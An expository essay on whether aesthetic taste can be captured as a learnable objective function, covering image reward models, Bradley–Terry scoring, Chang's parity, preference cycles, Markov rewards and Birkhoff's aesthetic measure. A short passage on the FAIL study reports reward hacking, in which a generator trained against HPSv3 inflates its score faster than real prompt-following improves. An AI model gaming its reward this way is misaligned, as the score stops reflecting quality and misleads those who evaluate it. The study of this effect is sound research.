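# Whether aesthetic preferences can be formalised as learnable objective functions

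## What it means to turn taste into an objective function

Formalising aesthetic preference means defining a mathematical function that takes in a picture, a melody or a passage of prose and returns a number for how beautiful, pleasing or stylish people find it. Early attempts used formulas written by hand, whereas engineers now fit machine-learning models to large numbers of human ratings or choices. Developers of image generators use these models to rank pictures and to train the generators. Philosophers have argued about standards of taste since the eighteenth century, and some of their arguments are reasons to think that any such number must leave something out.

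HPSv3 is a model that scores images according to which ones people are likely to choose. In *Position*, a critique of training image generators towards one standard of beauty, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) used it to score Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* (1893). The painting scored 5.23, while polished AI-generated images can reach about 10 to 15. Its score was close to the 5.31 average of Stable Diffusion 3, one of the weaker generators on the benchmark that HPSv3's developers published.

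That score predicts how the painting would fare when people compare it with other images, and has little to do with its standing in the history of art. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained the model on over a million comparisons. Typically an annotator saw two images for the same text prompt and picked one, weighing aesthetics, match to the prompt and overall coherence. A picture with a higher score should be picked more often. The score also depends on the caption, because the model takes both picture and text as input.

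### Objectives, rewards and reward models

An objective function assigns a number to each possible output of a system. Engineers call the number a reward if training raises it and a loss if training lowers it, and a minus sign turns one into the other. For some tasks, they can write the function directly. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded an image generator for drawing the right number of objects, using the formula 1 − |drawn − requested| / requested. If a user requests four cats and the generator draws three, the reward is 0.75.

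It is hard to measure whether people will like a picture, so developers use a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people would like an output. Its predictions serve as the reward when developers train another model. HPSv3 and PickScore, an earlier model of the same type, can both be used this way.

Liu and colleagues trained an image generator using PickScore as the reward model. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of images and PickScore scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 8, 9, 10 and 13 would become about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6. It then adjusts the generator to make images like the last one more likely and images like the first less likely, and repeats the process with new images. A penalty in the objective grows as the generator drifts from its original behaviour. When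 Liu and colleagues removed the penalty, image quality held up but the images lost their visual diversity. No person looks at the images during this training, so anything the generator learns about taste from it comes through the score.

### From choices to scores

Annotators supply choices, while training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the standard basis for reward models. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the form that engineers use:

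P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose that 55% of people choose picture A over picture B. The gap between their scores is then r_A − r_B = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Equal scores would predict an even split, and a gap of 2 would predict that 88% choose A.

A reward model has to infer such score gaps from the choices alone. Its loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With 55 votes for A and 45 for B, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.693 per vote, while a gap of 2 gives 1.03 because each of the 45 votes for B incurs a large loss. The minimum, 0.688, falls at a gap of 0.20. This is only slightly below the loss at zero, which is one reason near-ties take so many votes to settle. HPSv3 was trained on hardly any near-ties, because its developers kept only those annotator-judged pairs where confidence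 in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%, which would have excluded a 55–45 split.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every picture's score would change no prediction, so 5.23 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. If the other picture scores 10, the formula implies that about 99% of people would pick it over *The Scream*. That figure may be unreliable, because HPSv3 treats each score as a bell curve with its own width, which pulls predictions back towards an even split. The developers also trained it on pairs of pictures that shared a prompt, which Munch's painting and a glossy AI landscape do not.

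The formula also doesn't distinguish between different sources of a 55% preference for A. It gives the same gap whether 55 people in 100 always choose A or everybody wavers and chooses A slightly more often than not, although these are very different facts about taste.

### Liking, preferring and judging

Here, an aesthetic preference means liking one thing more than another for how it looks, sounds or reads, rather than for its use. A preference requires a comparison, but a person can enjoy looking at *The Scream* without comparing it with another picture. An annotator who dislikes both images in a pair may still have to pick one, so choices between pairs record preferences but not whether the annotator liked either image.

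Judging something beautiful is different from liking it. Nick Zangwill, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), explains the difference with Immanuel Kant's example of Canary wine. If one person enjoys the wine and another doesn't, neither thinks the other mistaken, but someone who calls a poem beautiful thinks that a person who denies it is wrong. On this view, even expertise about food is knowledge of what will please a normal palate, so the majority sets the standard. With beauty, Zangwill writes, "correctness is not hostage to what most people like or judge". An aesthetic judgement is therefore a claim that its maker can support and other people can dispute. It can also differ from the same person's preference, as when someone chooses a quiet watercolour for the bedroom wall but still holds that Munch's is the better painting.

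Aesthetic judgements also include calling something "delicate" or "garish". In an earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Zangwill calls judgements of beauty and ugliness "verdictive" and judgements of delicacy, elegance or dumpiness "substantive", and argues that the substantive ones describe particular ways of being beautiful or ugly. The philosopher Frank Sibley, whose work is set out in the encyclopedia's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), placed such terms between neutral description and overall verdict. For example, a neutral description of a drawing might mention its thin lines and pale washes. These give it the aesthetic quality of delicacy, which counts towards a favourable verdict. A critic who calls the drawing delicate can point to the lines and washes to get someone else to see it. "Garish" works the same way but counts against a work, though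 a critic might decide that a particular picture needed a garish sky.

Cova et al. (2018), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, surveyed more than 2,000 people in 19 countries and found that, contrary to Kant's account, most do not treat their own aesthetic judgements as valid for others. Zangwill had replied to an earlier study of this kind that people who tick a box about correctness are theorising, and that their theories often conflict with how they argue about music or furniture. His reply is plausible, but it makes the Kantian view hard to test because it discounts what people report about their own judgements. The survey at least shows that nobody can take the Kantian description of everyday taste for granted. There is still a distinction between liking something and judging it good, since plenty of people do argue about whether a film is any good, but an annotator's click looks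 the same whether it expresses a passing liking or a considered verdict.

The word "aesthetic" in a dataset may also cover freedom from generation errors. For *HPSv3++* (2026), a successor to HPSv3, annotators judged aesthetic quality separately from faithfulness to the prompt. Aesthetic quality included composition and colour, but also plausible anatomy, clear faces and the absence of obvious AI artefacts. These criteria are sensible for image generators, which can draw hands with six fingers, but they don't suit all art. Munch's figure has implausible anatomy and an unclear face, and most critics would count both among the painting's strengths.

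### Four claims

The question of whether taste can become an objective function runs together several claims that need different evidence.

- The representation claim: some function reproduces a person's or a group's aesthetic preferences.
- The learning claim: people can estimate this function from a finite number of ratings or choices, and the estimate holds for new works.
- The optimisation claim: the learned function stays a good guide when a system searches for whatever scores highest.
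- The adequacy claim: such a function captures everything that matters in aesthetic judgement.

The representation claim is the most modest, but it can still be false. If someone consistently prefers picture A to B, B to C and C to A, giving each picture a single score cannot reproduce those preferences.

Someone can accept that a function represents people's aesthetic preferences but doubt that it can be learned from their choices. HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv3, picked the image people preferred in 83.3% of test pairs from its own dataset, where guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy was 65.3% on the newer HPSv3 dataset, which adds real photographs and images from later generators. A sceptic about learning can grant that one function fitted people's preferences across both datasets, and argue that the older choices were not enough to identify it. Part of the fall probably reflects harder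 pairs, since HPSv3 also does worse on the newer dataset (76.9% against 85.4%) despite having trained on data of that kind. But HPSv2's accuracy fell about twice as much, and the rest of its fall looks like a failure to generalise to new kinds of images.

Someone else may accept that taste can be learned but reject optimising for it. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image generator FLUX in two ways. Training it directly against a frozen copy of HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score to 12.21, while training it to imitate images from a stronger generator produced a score of only 10.82. But the imitation-trained version did better on UniGen-Bench, which tests how well pictures follow their prompts, scoring 62.17 against 58.50. A second pair of training algorithms gave the same pattern. HPSv3's annotators were supposed to consider how well each picture matched its prompt, so a higher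 HPSv3 score should have come with better prompt-following.

The FAIL paper calls this reward hacking and says that prompt-following scores degrade. Its figures support a milder claim, that the reward score rises faster than the qualities it stands for. On the prompt-following test, the reward-trained version did not fall below the 58.22 scored by ordinary fine-tuning on example images. Over-optimisation is a further stage, in which the reward score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. HPSv3's accuracy on ordinary pairs does not reveal either problem, because training pushes the generator towards pictures unlike those in the test set.

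Someone can reject adequacy and still accept all the rest. Guo and colleagues come close to this position. They accept that a population has an average preference in a statistical sense, and that reward models find pleasing images, as their developers claim. They object to the task itself and think a model that performs it better does more harm. They borrow the term "value capture" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen for what happens when an institution expresses a rich value as a simple number and the number then replaces the value, as can happen with grade averages in education.

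That complaint is largely about power, and about users who ask for an ugly picture and get a pretty one. The philosophical objection would remain even if every user were content. Even if HPSv3 predicted every choice perfectly, including when a generator was optimised against it, Zangwill's view of correctness would leave open whether *The Scream* is a better painting than the pictures that score higher. A defender of adequacy could reply by fitting the function to the considered verdicts of good critics instead of the quick choices of annotators. This would improve on HPSv3, but somebody would have to decide who the good critics are, and that is an aesthetic judgement too.

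## Whether tastes can be placed on a single numerical scale

A person's aesthetic preferences fit on a single scale if every work can be given a number so that the person prefers whichever of two works has the higher number and is indifferent when the numbers are equal. This is the simplest form of the representation claim, and economists worked out in the 1950s which preferences allow it. The preferences must be complete, which means that for any two works the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, so someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, must like A at least as much as C. The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so any preferences that numbers represent must be too.

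These two conditions are also enough for a finite collection. Each work's score can be the number of works in the collection that the person likes no better than that work. The images that a screen can show at a given resolution form a finite collection, though an extremely large one. Uncountable sets need a further condition. Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that adding continuity is enough for designs described by a few continuously varying measurements. Continuity means that if someone prefers A to B, they also prefer anything sufficiently close to A to anything sufficiently close to B.

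No set of numerical scores can represent a viewer who ranks designs by balance and looks at colour only to break exact ties. At each level of balance, there would have to be a gap between the scores for the dullest and richest colours, and the gaps for different levels could not overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of balance but only countably many fractions.

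If preferences are complete and transitive, the works can be ranked, but Bradley–Terry scores must also reproduce how often people choose each work over another. The difference between two works' scores is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who choose the first over the second. Such scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons (*Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, 2026). If 60% of people choose A over B and 60% choose B over C, the model requires about 69% to choose A over C. If only 60% do, the order A, B, C is still transitive, but no Bradley–Terry scores fit the choices exactly.

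### Works that are on a par

Completeness looks harmless until someone has to compare very different works. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two things can be comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. Her main example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. The blog post *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out the first part of her case, known as the small-improvement argument, in steps:

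1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo.
2. Mozart+, an imagined Mozart with some small improvement in creativity, is more creative than Mozart.
3. Mozart+ is not more creative than Michelangelo.
4. Therefore Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative either.

The conclusion follows because, if two people are equally creative, anyone more creative than one must also be more creative than the other. Chang credits the argument to Ronald de Sousa and thinks it applies to beauty as well. She suggests that even a philistine who knows no paintings could accept that some improvements to one painting would not settle whether it was more beautiful than another.

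Mozart and Michelangelo might still not be comparable at all. To rule this out, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, gets slightly worse in one respect at a time, and ends with Talentlessi, who is very bad. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang claims that one small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair of very different artists incomparable. Working back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Since none of the usual three relations holds between them, there must be a fourth, which she calls being "on a par".

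One reply is that people don't know which artist is more creative. Chang answers with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the original jasmine, but still not better than the coffee. People have authority over what tastes better to them, so it is hard to see what fact they could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades before the tea arrives, so Chang switched to two dresses hanging side by side. An annotator comparing two images on a screen can likewise see both at once.

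This answer works better for preferences than for judgements, since a claim that one painting has more merit can be mistaken in ways that a report of liking usually can't. Even for preferences it is not conclusive, because people notice small differences more easily between similar things than between dissimilar ones. A drinker could like the coffee very slightly more without noticing, and still notice the improvement from one jasmine to the other.

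Another reply appeals to vagueness. "More creative than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it may be neither true nor false that Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. The series of sculptors then resembles the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although taking away enough grains must. Chang points out that an argument of this form can be sound. For example, 0 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another. She also observes that comparability does not seem to come in degrees, though she doubts that this settles the matter. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, finds her case against the appeal to ignorance convincing but asks whether her series is a heap paradox. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than".

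Chang later argues against vagueness on the grounds that if a choice is difficult only because a word is vague, people may sharpen the word arbitrarily or toss a coin, but a coin toss is not a proper way to settle a hard choice between careers. That is plausible for careers, and perhaps for a museum that can afford only one of two paintings, but much less so for someone choosing a poster, who can surely toss a coin. So for everyday taste, vagueness remains at least as good an explanation as parity.

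### What a Bradley–Terry score does with parity

Suppose viewers split evenly between a portrait and a landscape. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two pictures equal scores, as it would for two copies of the same picture. Parity and indifference can both produce an even split, so the scores do not distinguish between them. Parity does not always produce an even split, since someone who finds the two pictures on a par may still pick the portrait every time out of habit.

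A third picture can expose the difference. Suppose that 90% of viewers choose A+, a slightly improved version of the portrait, over A, but viewers still split evenly between A+ and B. If A and B were equal in the model's sense, 90% would also choose A+ over B. With the same number of votes for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A. With these scores, the model predicts that only 76% will choose A+ over A and that 64% will choose A+ over B. It therefore understates the preference for A+ over A and predicts a preference for A+ over B that viewers don't show. This error occurs whether the cause is parity, vagueness or the difficulty of comparing unlike things.

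The same gap exists in reinforcement learning more generally. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) notes that a reward function can encode only goals that satisfy completeness, which excludes goals involving incomparable values. It recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals while still using rewards where they fit.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that a system making decisions for people should recognise hard choices and give people a distinctive role in them. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her project to build such systems, in which the software flags a hard choice and returns it to the people concerned. They clarify which values matter most, and their answer affects both the outcome and the algorithm's later behaviour. Recruitment is one test area, and the team is also prototyping an app for personal choices.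 The project was planned as one year of work with toy models. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she warned that on the present course "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment".

An image generator built this way might show a user two pictures and ask whether colour or composition matters more. That would suit a designer working on one poster, but it would be hard to use in training like that of Liu and colleagues, where nobody looks at the images. The system would also have to find the hard choices first. Ordinary pairwise votes do not identify them, so developers would need tests with small improvements, or separate ratings for each quality that matters.

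### Preferences that go round in a circle

Pooled preferences can be intransitive even when every viewer has a complete and consistent ranking. Suppose three viewers rank three pictures, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three viewers prefer A to B (ABC and CAB), two prefer B to C (ABC and BCA), and two prefer C to A (BCA and CAB).

Each two-to-one vote has log-odds of ln 2, or 0.693, so the log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.08, but under the Bradley–Terry model they must sum to zero. Each picture wins half of its comparisons overall, so the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. It captures none of the pattern in the votes, and its average loss is 0.693 per vote, the same as guessing. Predicting a two-thirds chance for the majority's choice in each pair would reduce this to 0.637.

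The problem extends beyond Bradley–Terry. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) requires only that a reward function give the higher score to whichever option the majority prefers, and proves that such a function exists exactly when the majority's preferences are transitive. Scoring each viewer's preferences separately would remove this cycle, but someone would then have to decide whose score to use.

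A single person might also have circular preferences. The same paper assumes that individuals cannot, whereas *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains human cycles by different attributes dominating different comparisons. For example, the three viewers could be replaced by one who compares pictures on colour, composition and subject and picks whichever wins on two of the three. If the rankings on those qualities are ABC, BCA and CAB, that viewer will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A model meant to predict people's choices has to account for these preferences, even if someone could call them irrational and ask the viewer to reconsider. The example shows that cycles are possible, but not how common they are when people choose between pictures.

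A model can represent a cycle if it scores pairs of pictures instead of single pictures. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each item a list of numbers and combines two lists into a score that changes sign when the items swap places. For the three pictures, it would be enough to space them equally around a circle and score each pair by the sine of the angle between them. Multiplying the sine by 0.8 gives each step around the circle a score of about 0.693, the log-odds of the two-to-one vote.

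When picture A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no picture is best. A generator that always moved to whichever picture beat its current one would go from B to A, from A to C, and back to B. One solution is to treat the choice as a game between two players and look for a strategy that no picture beats more than half the time. Here that means showing each picture a third of the time, which is reasonable for a gallery's home page but doesn't help someone who has to choose one book cover.

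### Playlists and exhibitions

Scores for single works also don't determine the worth of a collection. Suppose three songs score 9, 8 and 7, and the worth of a playlist is the sum of its songs' scores. The best three-song playlist is then the top song played three times, with a total of 27, while playing all three songs gives 24. Banning repeats would fix this case, but a playlist of near-identical ballads could still score highest.

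Adding up scores for individual tracks cannot represent a preference for contrast. Suppose a listener choosing two tracks, each loud or quiet, prefers one of each, in either order, to two of the same kind. Let L and Q be the scores of a loud and a quiet track. Because the listener prefers the mixed playlist to two loud tracks, L + Q > 2L, so Q > L. Because the listener also prefers it to two quiet tracks, L + Q > 2Q, so L > Q, which contradicts the first result.

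Giving tracks different scores in first and second place does not help, because the two mixed playlists together use the same tracks in the same places as the two uniform playlists, so both pairs have the same total. Debreu showed in 1960 that sums work when at least three components matter and preferences among any of them do not depend on the rest. Taste often breaks the second condition. This can happen within a single work too, because goods can form what Chang calls "organic unities", in which a small loss in one respect improves the whole.

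Reinforcement learning usually scores a sequence by adding up a reward for each step. The reward is called Markov if it depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions), an ordering of policies, or an ordering of whole sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they found a task and an environment with no suitable Markov reward.

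One of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever it is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward can rank the four acceptable policies above all others. Another example has the same structure as a curator hanging one picture in each of two rooms, who wants one abstract and one figurative picture and doesn't mind which goes where. If both acceptable arrangements earn the highest total reward, then the abstract and the figurative picture must earn the same in each room, so two abstracts would earn just as much as one of each.

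Abel and colleagues also tested how often a task has no suitable reward, by generating random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some sets had none, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. An exhibition brief that many dissimilar shows would satisfy is a task with dissimilar acceptable policies. But random tasks in tiny environments give little idea of how often real briefs would have no suitable reward.

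Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a Markov reward requires. Preferences over sequences must be complete and transitive, satisfy two standard conditions about gambles, and satisfy a further condition about time. With all five conditions, the value of a sequence that begins with step t and continues with h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

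where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. In a playlist, an opening track would add a fixed amount and perhaps shrink the value of everything after it. It could narrow the difference between two continuations but never reverse their order. A listener who wants something loud after a quiet opening and something quiet after a loud one has exactly that reversal.

### Enlarging the state

The standard reply is to put more information into the state. If the state in the curator's second room includes what hangs in the first, a reward of 1 for a contrasting picture solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues show that this always works in principle. Given their first four conditions, the reward for each step can be the change in the value of the whole history so far:

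r = u(history with the new step) − u(history)

If a playlist of one loud track is worth 5, adding a quiet track might raise its value to 9, while adding a second loud track instead might raise it to 6. The reward for adding the quiet track is then 4, and the reward for adding the loud one is 1. The rewards for all the tracks in a finished playlist add up to its value.

The reply is correct, but it scores whole listening histories instead of individual songs, so it requires a complete memory of what came before. A library of 1,000 songs needs only 1,000 scores if each song is scored separately, but it allows 10¹⁵ possible histories of five tracks. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning. A model could generalise across similar histories, but only with evidence about how tracks affect one another.

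A reward that depends on the past often needs only a short summary of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains how a reward machine, which moves between a fixed number of internal states, can store just the memory that a reward needs. A machine that records whether the last track was loud could represent the preference of the listener who wants contrast. Reward machines cannot keep an unbounded count, but *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends the method to tasks that involve counting. A rule that a playlist must balance loud and quiet tracks would need this extension if the playlist could be any length, but not if it were capped at twenty tracks.

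### Sets of scores, vectors and whole sequences

The obvious way to handle parity, which enlarging the state does not address, is to keep several scoring functions and call one work better than another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose picture A scores 9 for colour and 5 for composition, B scores 5 and 9, and A+ scores 9.5 and 5. One function gives colour 70% of the weight and the other gives it 30%. Both functions rank A+ above A, but they disagree on whether either picture is better than B.

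| Picture | Colour weighted 70% | Colour weighted 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.80 | 6.20 |
| B | 6.20 | 7.80 |
| A+ | 8.15 | 6.35 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, but they rank B differently relative to each, as in the small-improvement argument. This repair fits the vagueness view especially well, because each function can represent one way of making "better than" precise. Chang thinks partial orderings like this still leave something out, because they don't distinguish works that are on a par from works that are incomparable.

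This becomes a practical problem when a system has to choose. If its developers program it to pick the picture whose lower score is highest, it picks A+, because A+ gets 6.35 and B gets 6.20. The rule produces a single ranking again and places A+ above B, which the set of functions was meant to avoid.

Vector rewards go further and keep colour and composition as separate numbers with no weights. Without weights, one picture is clearly better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. This leaves too many pairs unranked. A picture scoring 9 for colour and 5 for composition would not rank above one scoring 0 and 5.5, though few people would hesitate to choose it and both of the weighted functions above score it much higher. Chang's argument depends on such easy cases, since it relies on the judgement that Mozart is better than Talentlessi. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021)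 defends vectors against David Silver and colleagues, who hold that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. A single reward can do this only after somebody has chosen the weights, while a vector lets users put off that choice until they have seen the pictures.

Scoring whole sequences accounts for contrast and order directly, but the main difficulty is collecting evidence. An annotator can compare two images in seconds, whereas comparing two twenty-track playlists takes a couple of hours and produces a single judgement, with little indication of which tracks influenced it. A score for whole sequences must also meet the same conditions as a score for single works. Two exhibitions can be on a par, just as two paintings can, and the majority preferences of three visitors can form a cycle across three exhibitions.

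## Formulas for beauty: order, complexity and compression

Even after showing that someone's preferences fit on a scale, we still have to work out each object's score. The oldest way to do this is to write a formula by hand, and most of the formulas people have tried weigh an object's order against its complexity.

In 1725, the philosopher Francis Hutcheson held that people find shapes beautiful when they have "uniformity amidst variety", and he illustrated this with two rankings of polygons. The first compares polygons with the same number of sides. *Uniformity, Variety, and the Beauty of Polygons* points out that only uniformity counts in this ranking, so a regular pentagon ranks above every irregular one. The second compares regular polygons with each other. Here variety counts, so the hexagon ranks above the square and the square above the equilateral triangle.

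In work published in 1876, Gustav Fechner, a German physicist who helped to found experimental psychology, asked people to choose among rectangles. Their favourites were close to the golden rectangle, whose long side is about 1.618 times its short side. His method of asking people has lasted better than this result. Phillips et al. (2010), who repeated his experiment with more natural-looking objects in *Fechner's Aesthetics Revisited*, note that much of the later evidence goes against a preference for the golden rectangle. The psychologist Edward Thorndike observed in *Individual Differences in Judgments of the Beauty of Simple Forms* that even where the average favours the golden section, individual judgements vary greatly.

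### Birkhoff's measure

The American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed the best-known formula in his book *Aesthetic Measure* (1933). He thought that looking at something takes an effort of attention, which grows with its complexity C, and that a feeling of value rewards the effort if the thing turns out to have order O. The measure is the order obtained per unit of effort:

M = O / C

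Birkhoff defined O and C separately for each class of object, including vases, melodies and lines of poetry. Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, sets out his rules for polygons. C is the number of distinct straight lines that contain the polygon's sides, and O = V + E + R + HV − F, where:

- V is 1 if the shape is symmetrical about a vertical axis, and 0 if not.
- E is 1 if the shape looks well balanced, with its centre at least a sixth of its width in from either edge. It is 0 if the centre is nearer the edge than that, and −1 if the shape looks as if it would topple.
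- R rewards rotational symmetry. For a shape that also has vertical symmetry, it is half the number of positions in which the shape looks the same, up to a maximum of 3.
- HV is 2 if every side is horizontal or vertical, 1 for certain looser fits to a grid, and 0 otherwise.
- F is a penalty of 1 for one fault and 2 for more than one. Faults include very sharp angles, sides running in too many directions, and having no symmetry at all.

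An upright square scores 1 for vertical symmetry, 1 for balance, 2 for rotational symmetry (four matching positions, divided by 2) and 2 for fitting the grid perfectly, and it has no faults. Its order is 6 and its sides lie on four lines, so M = 6/4 = 1.5. An irregular quadrilateral that is balanced but whose four sides all slope differently scores 1 for balance and loses 2 for faults, because it has no symmetry and too many directions. Its order is 1 − 2 = −1 and its sides also lie on four lines, so M = −1/4 = −0.25.

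| Polygon | V | E | R | HV | F | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Upright rectangle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Equilateral triangle | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.17 |
| Six-pointed star | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Irregular quadrilateral | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −0.25 |

No polygon scores higher than the upright square. Order cannot exceed 7, so a shape on five or more lines scores at most 1.4, and the few shapes on three or four lines are easy to check. Birkhoff noted this "theorem" but warned that such mathematics becomes "a mere game if carried too far". The result depends heavily on his choice of terms, since without HV the square would drop to 1.00 and the equilateral triangle would rank first.

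Dividing order by complexity is another choice, and the French information theorist Abraham Moles multiplied them instead. The square and the six-pointed star both have an order of 6, so the square scores higher under division (1.5 against 1) and the star scores higher under multiplication (36 against 24). Multiplication is closer to Hutcheson's view that variety adds to beauty.

### Testing the measure on people

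Birkhoff checked his measure against his own sense of beauty. Psychologists then compared it with other people's. Douchová lists five such studies from 1936 to 1955, on polygons and other objects, none of which confirmed the measure.

Hübner and Ufken (2023) tested Birkhoff's measure more recently in *On the beauty of vases*. They drew 25 vases that differed in width and in the curvature of their outline, and 60 people, mostly university students, rated how much they liked each one. For vases, Birkhoff's complexity is the number of notable points on the outline, such as the neck and the belly, and his order is the number of distances between them that are in a 1:1 or 1:2 ratio. The measure's correlation with the average ratings was 0.20, too small to distinguish from chance with 25 vases.

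On average, each participant's ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the mean of everyone else's, so there was a shared pattern to predict. The measure missed it partly because it gave the 25 vases only two different scores. It awards a point for a ratio of exactly 1:2 but nothing for a near miss. An extended version that gives partial credit for near misses reached a correlation of 0.48.

Hübner and Ufken's formula, which used only width and curvature, accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings, but they fitted its eight coefficients to only 25 averages and did not test it on new vases. The result still suggests that Birkhoff was right to look for beauty in proportions, though he chose the wrong ones. He wanted the neck of a vase to be half as wide as its belly. The participants preferred narrower necks, and the best ratio of neck to belly varied from 0.34 to 0.47 depending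 on the width of the vase.

For polygons, people seem to like some of what Birkhoff counted as order but not to mind complexity. In *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape* (2015), participants preferred partly symmetrical shapes, as V would suggest. They also preferred shapes with longer outlines and, when outline length was held constant, shapes with more indentations. More indentations usually mean more lines, which increase C and lower the score.

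One defence of Birkhoff is that the experiments measured what volunteers preferred, whereas he was trying to assess the object itself. Harold McWhinnie made this point in a 1968 review that Douchová discusses. If M is about aesthetic judgement, students' preferences do not refute it. But M then needs another test, and the obvious one, asking people trained in art, has given conflicting results. Douchová reports experiments in which artists liked irregular things more than other people did, but the art magazine Studio International (1972) described a study in which artists preferred simple polygons and non-artists preferred complex ones.

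On this evidence, Birkhoff's measure does not represent the average viewer's preferences, though it could represent somebody's. Agreement between groups about simple shapes better supports the representation claim. In *Cultural Relativity in Aesthetic Judgments* (1971), 179 British students rated 131 designs and 135 polygons, and their average ratings closely matched those of 115 Japanese students. This suggests that a function for average liking of polygons exists, but not that anyone has formulated it.

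Later formulas in Birkhoff's style have more adjustable parts. *An Order-Complexity Model for Aesthetic Quality Assessment of Symbolic Homophony Music Scores* (2023) rates sheet music with a fraction of the same form:

M = (ω₁ · harmony + ω₂ · symmetry + θ₁) / (ω₃ · entropy + ω₄ · K-complexity + θ₂)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the notes are, and Kolmogorov complexity (K-complexity) is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the musical score. The formula has four weights and two constants that somebody has to choose. If they are fitted to people's ratings, the formula becomes a small learned scorer.

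### The inverted U and ease of processing

Rudolf Arnheim, a psychologist of art, thought that too little complexity was as bad as too much. *Echoes of the Land* (2025), a paper on an art installation that simulates earthquakes, quotes his remark that "Order without complexity causes boredom". Birkhoff's ratio cannot express this, since for a given amount of order it is always higher for the simpler object.

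Daniel Berlyne, who revived experimental aesthetics around 1970, built the point into his theory. He held that complexity, novelty and ambiguity all raise a viewer's arousal, and that a moderate rise is pleasant while a large one is unpleasant. Liking therefore climbs with complexity to a peak and then falls, in the shape of an upside-down U. A simple formula with this shape is:

liking = 10 − (c − 5)²

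where c is complexity on a scale from 0 to 10. A pattern of complexity 5 scores 10, and patterns of complexity 3 and 7 both score 6. The physicist Karl Svozil, in *Aesthetic complexity*, likewise places appealing forms within a bracket between monotony and chaos.

According to the processing-fluency theory, which Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) set out in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, beauty lies in the experience of perceiving, and the more easily someone takes a thing in, the more they like it. Symmetry, strong contrast and familiarity all make things easier to take in, which would explain why several of Birkhoff's terms seem reasonable even though his sum doesn't work.

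The theories lead to different predictions about very simple things and about repetition. Berlyne would expect people to like a moderately intricate rosette more than a plain disc, but if only ease of processing mattered, they would prefer the disc. For repetition, suppose that hearing a tune several times lowers its effective complexity by 1. With the formula above, a difficult tune at 7 moves to 6 and its score rises from 6 to 9, while an easy tune at 4 moves to 3 and its score falls from 9 to 6. On the fluency theory, people should like both tunes more because both become easier to process.

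Defenders of fluency can explain boredom by adding that ease is pleasant only when it is unexpected. People expect a plain disc to be easy to process, so they get little pleasure from it, but they get more from a rosette that suddenly makes sense. With this addition, the theory can also predict an inverted U, which makes it more plausible but harder to test against Berlyne's.

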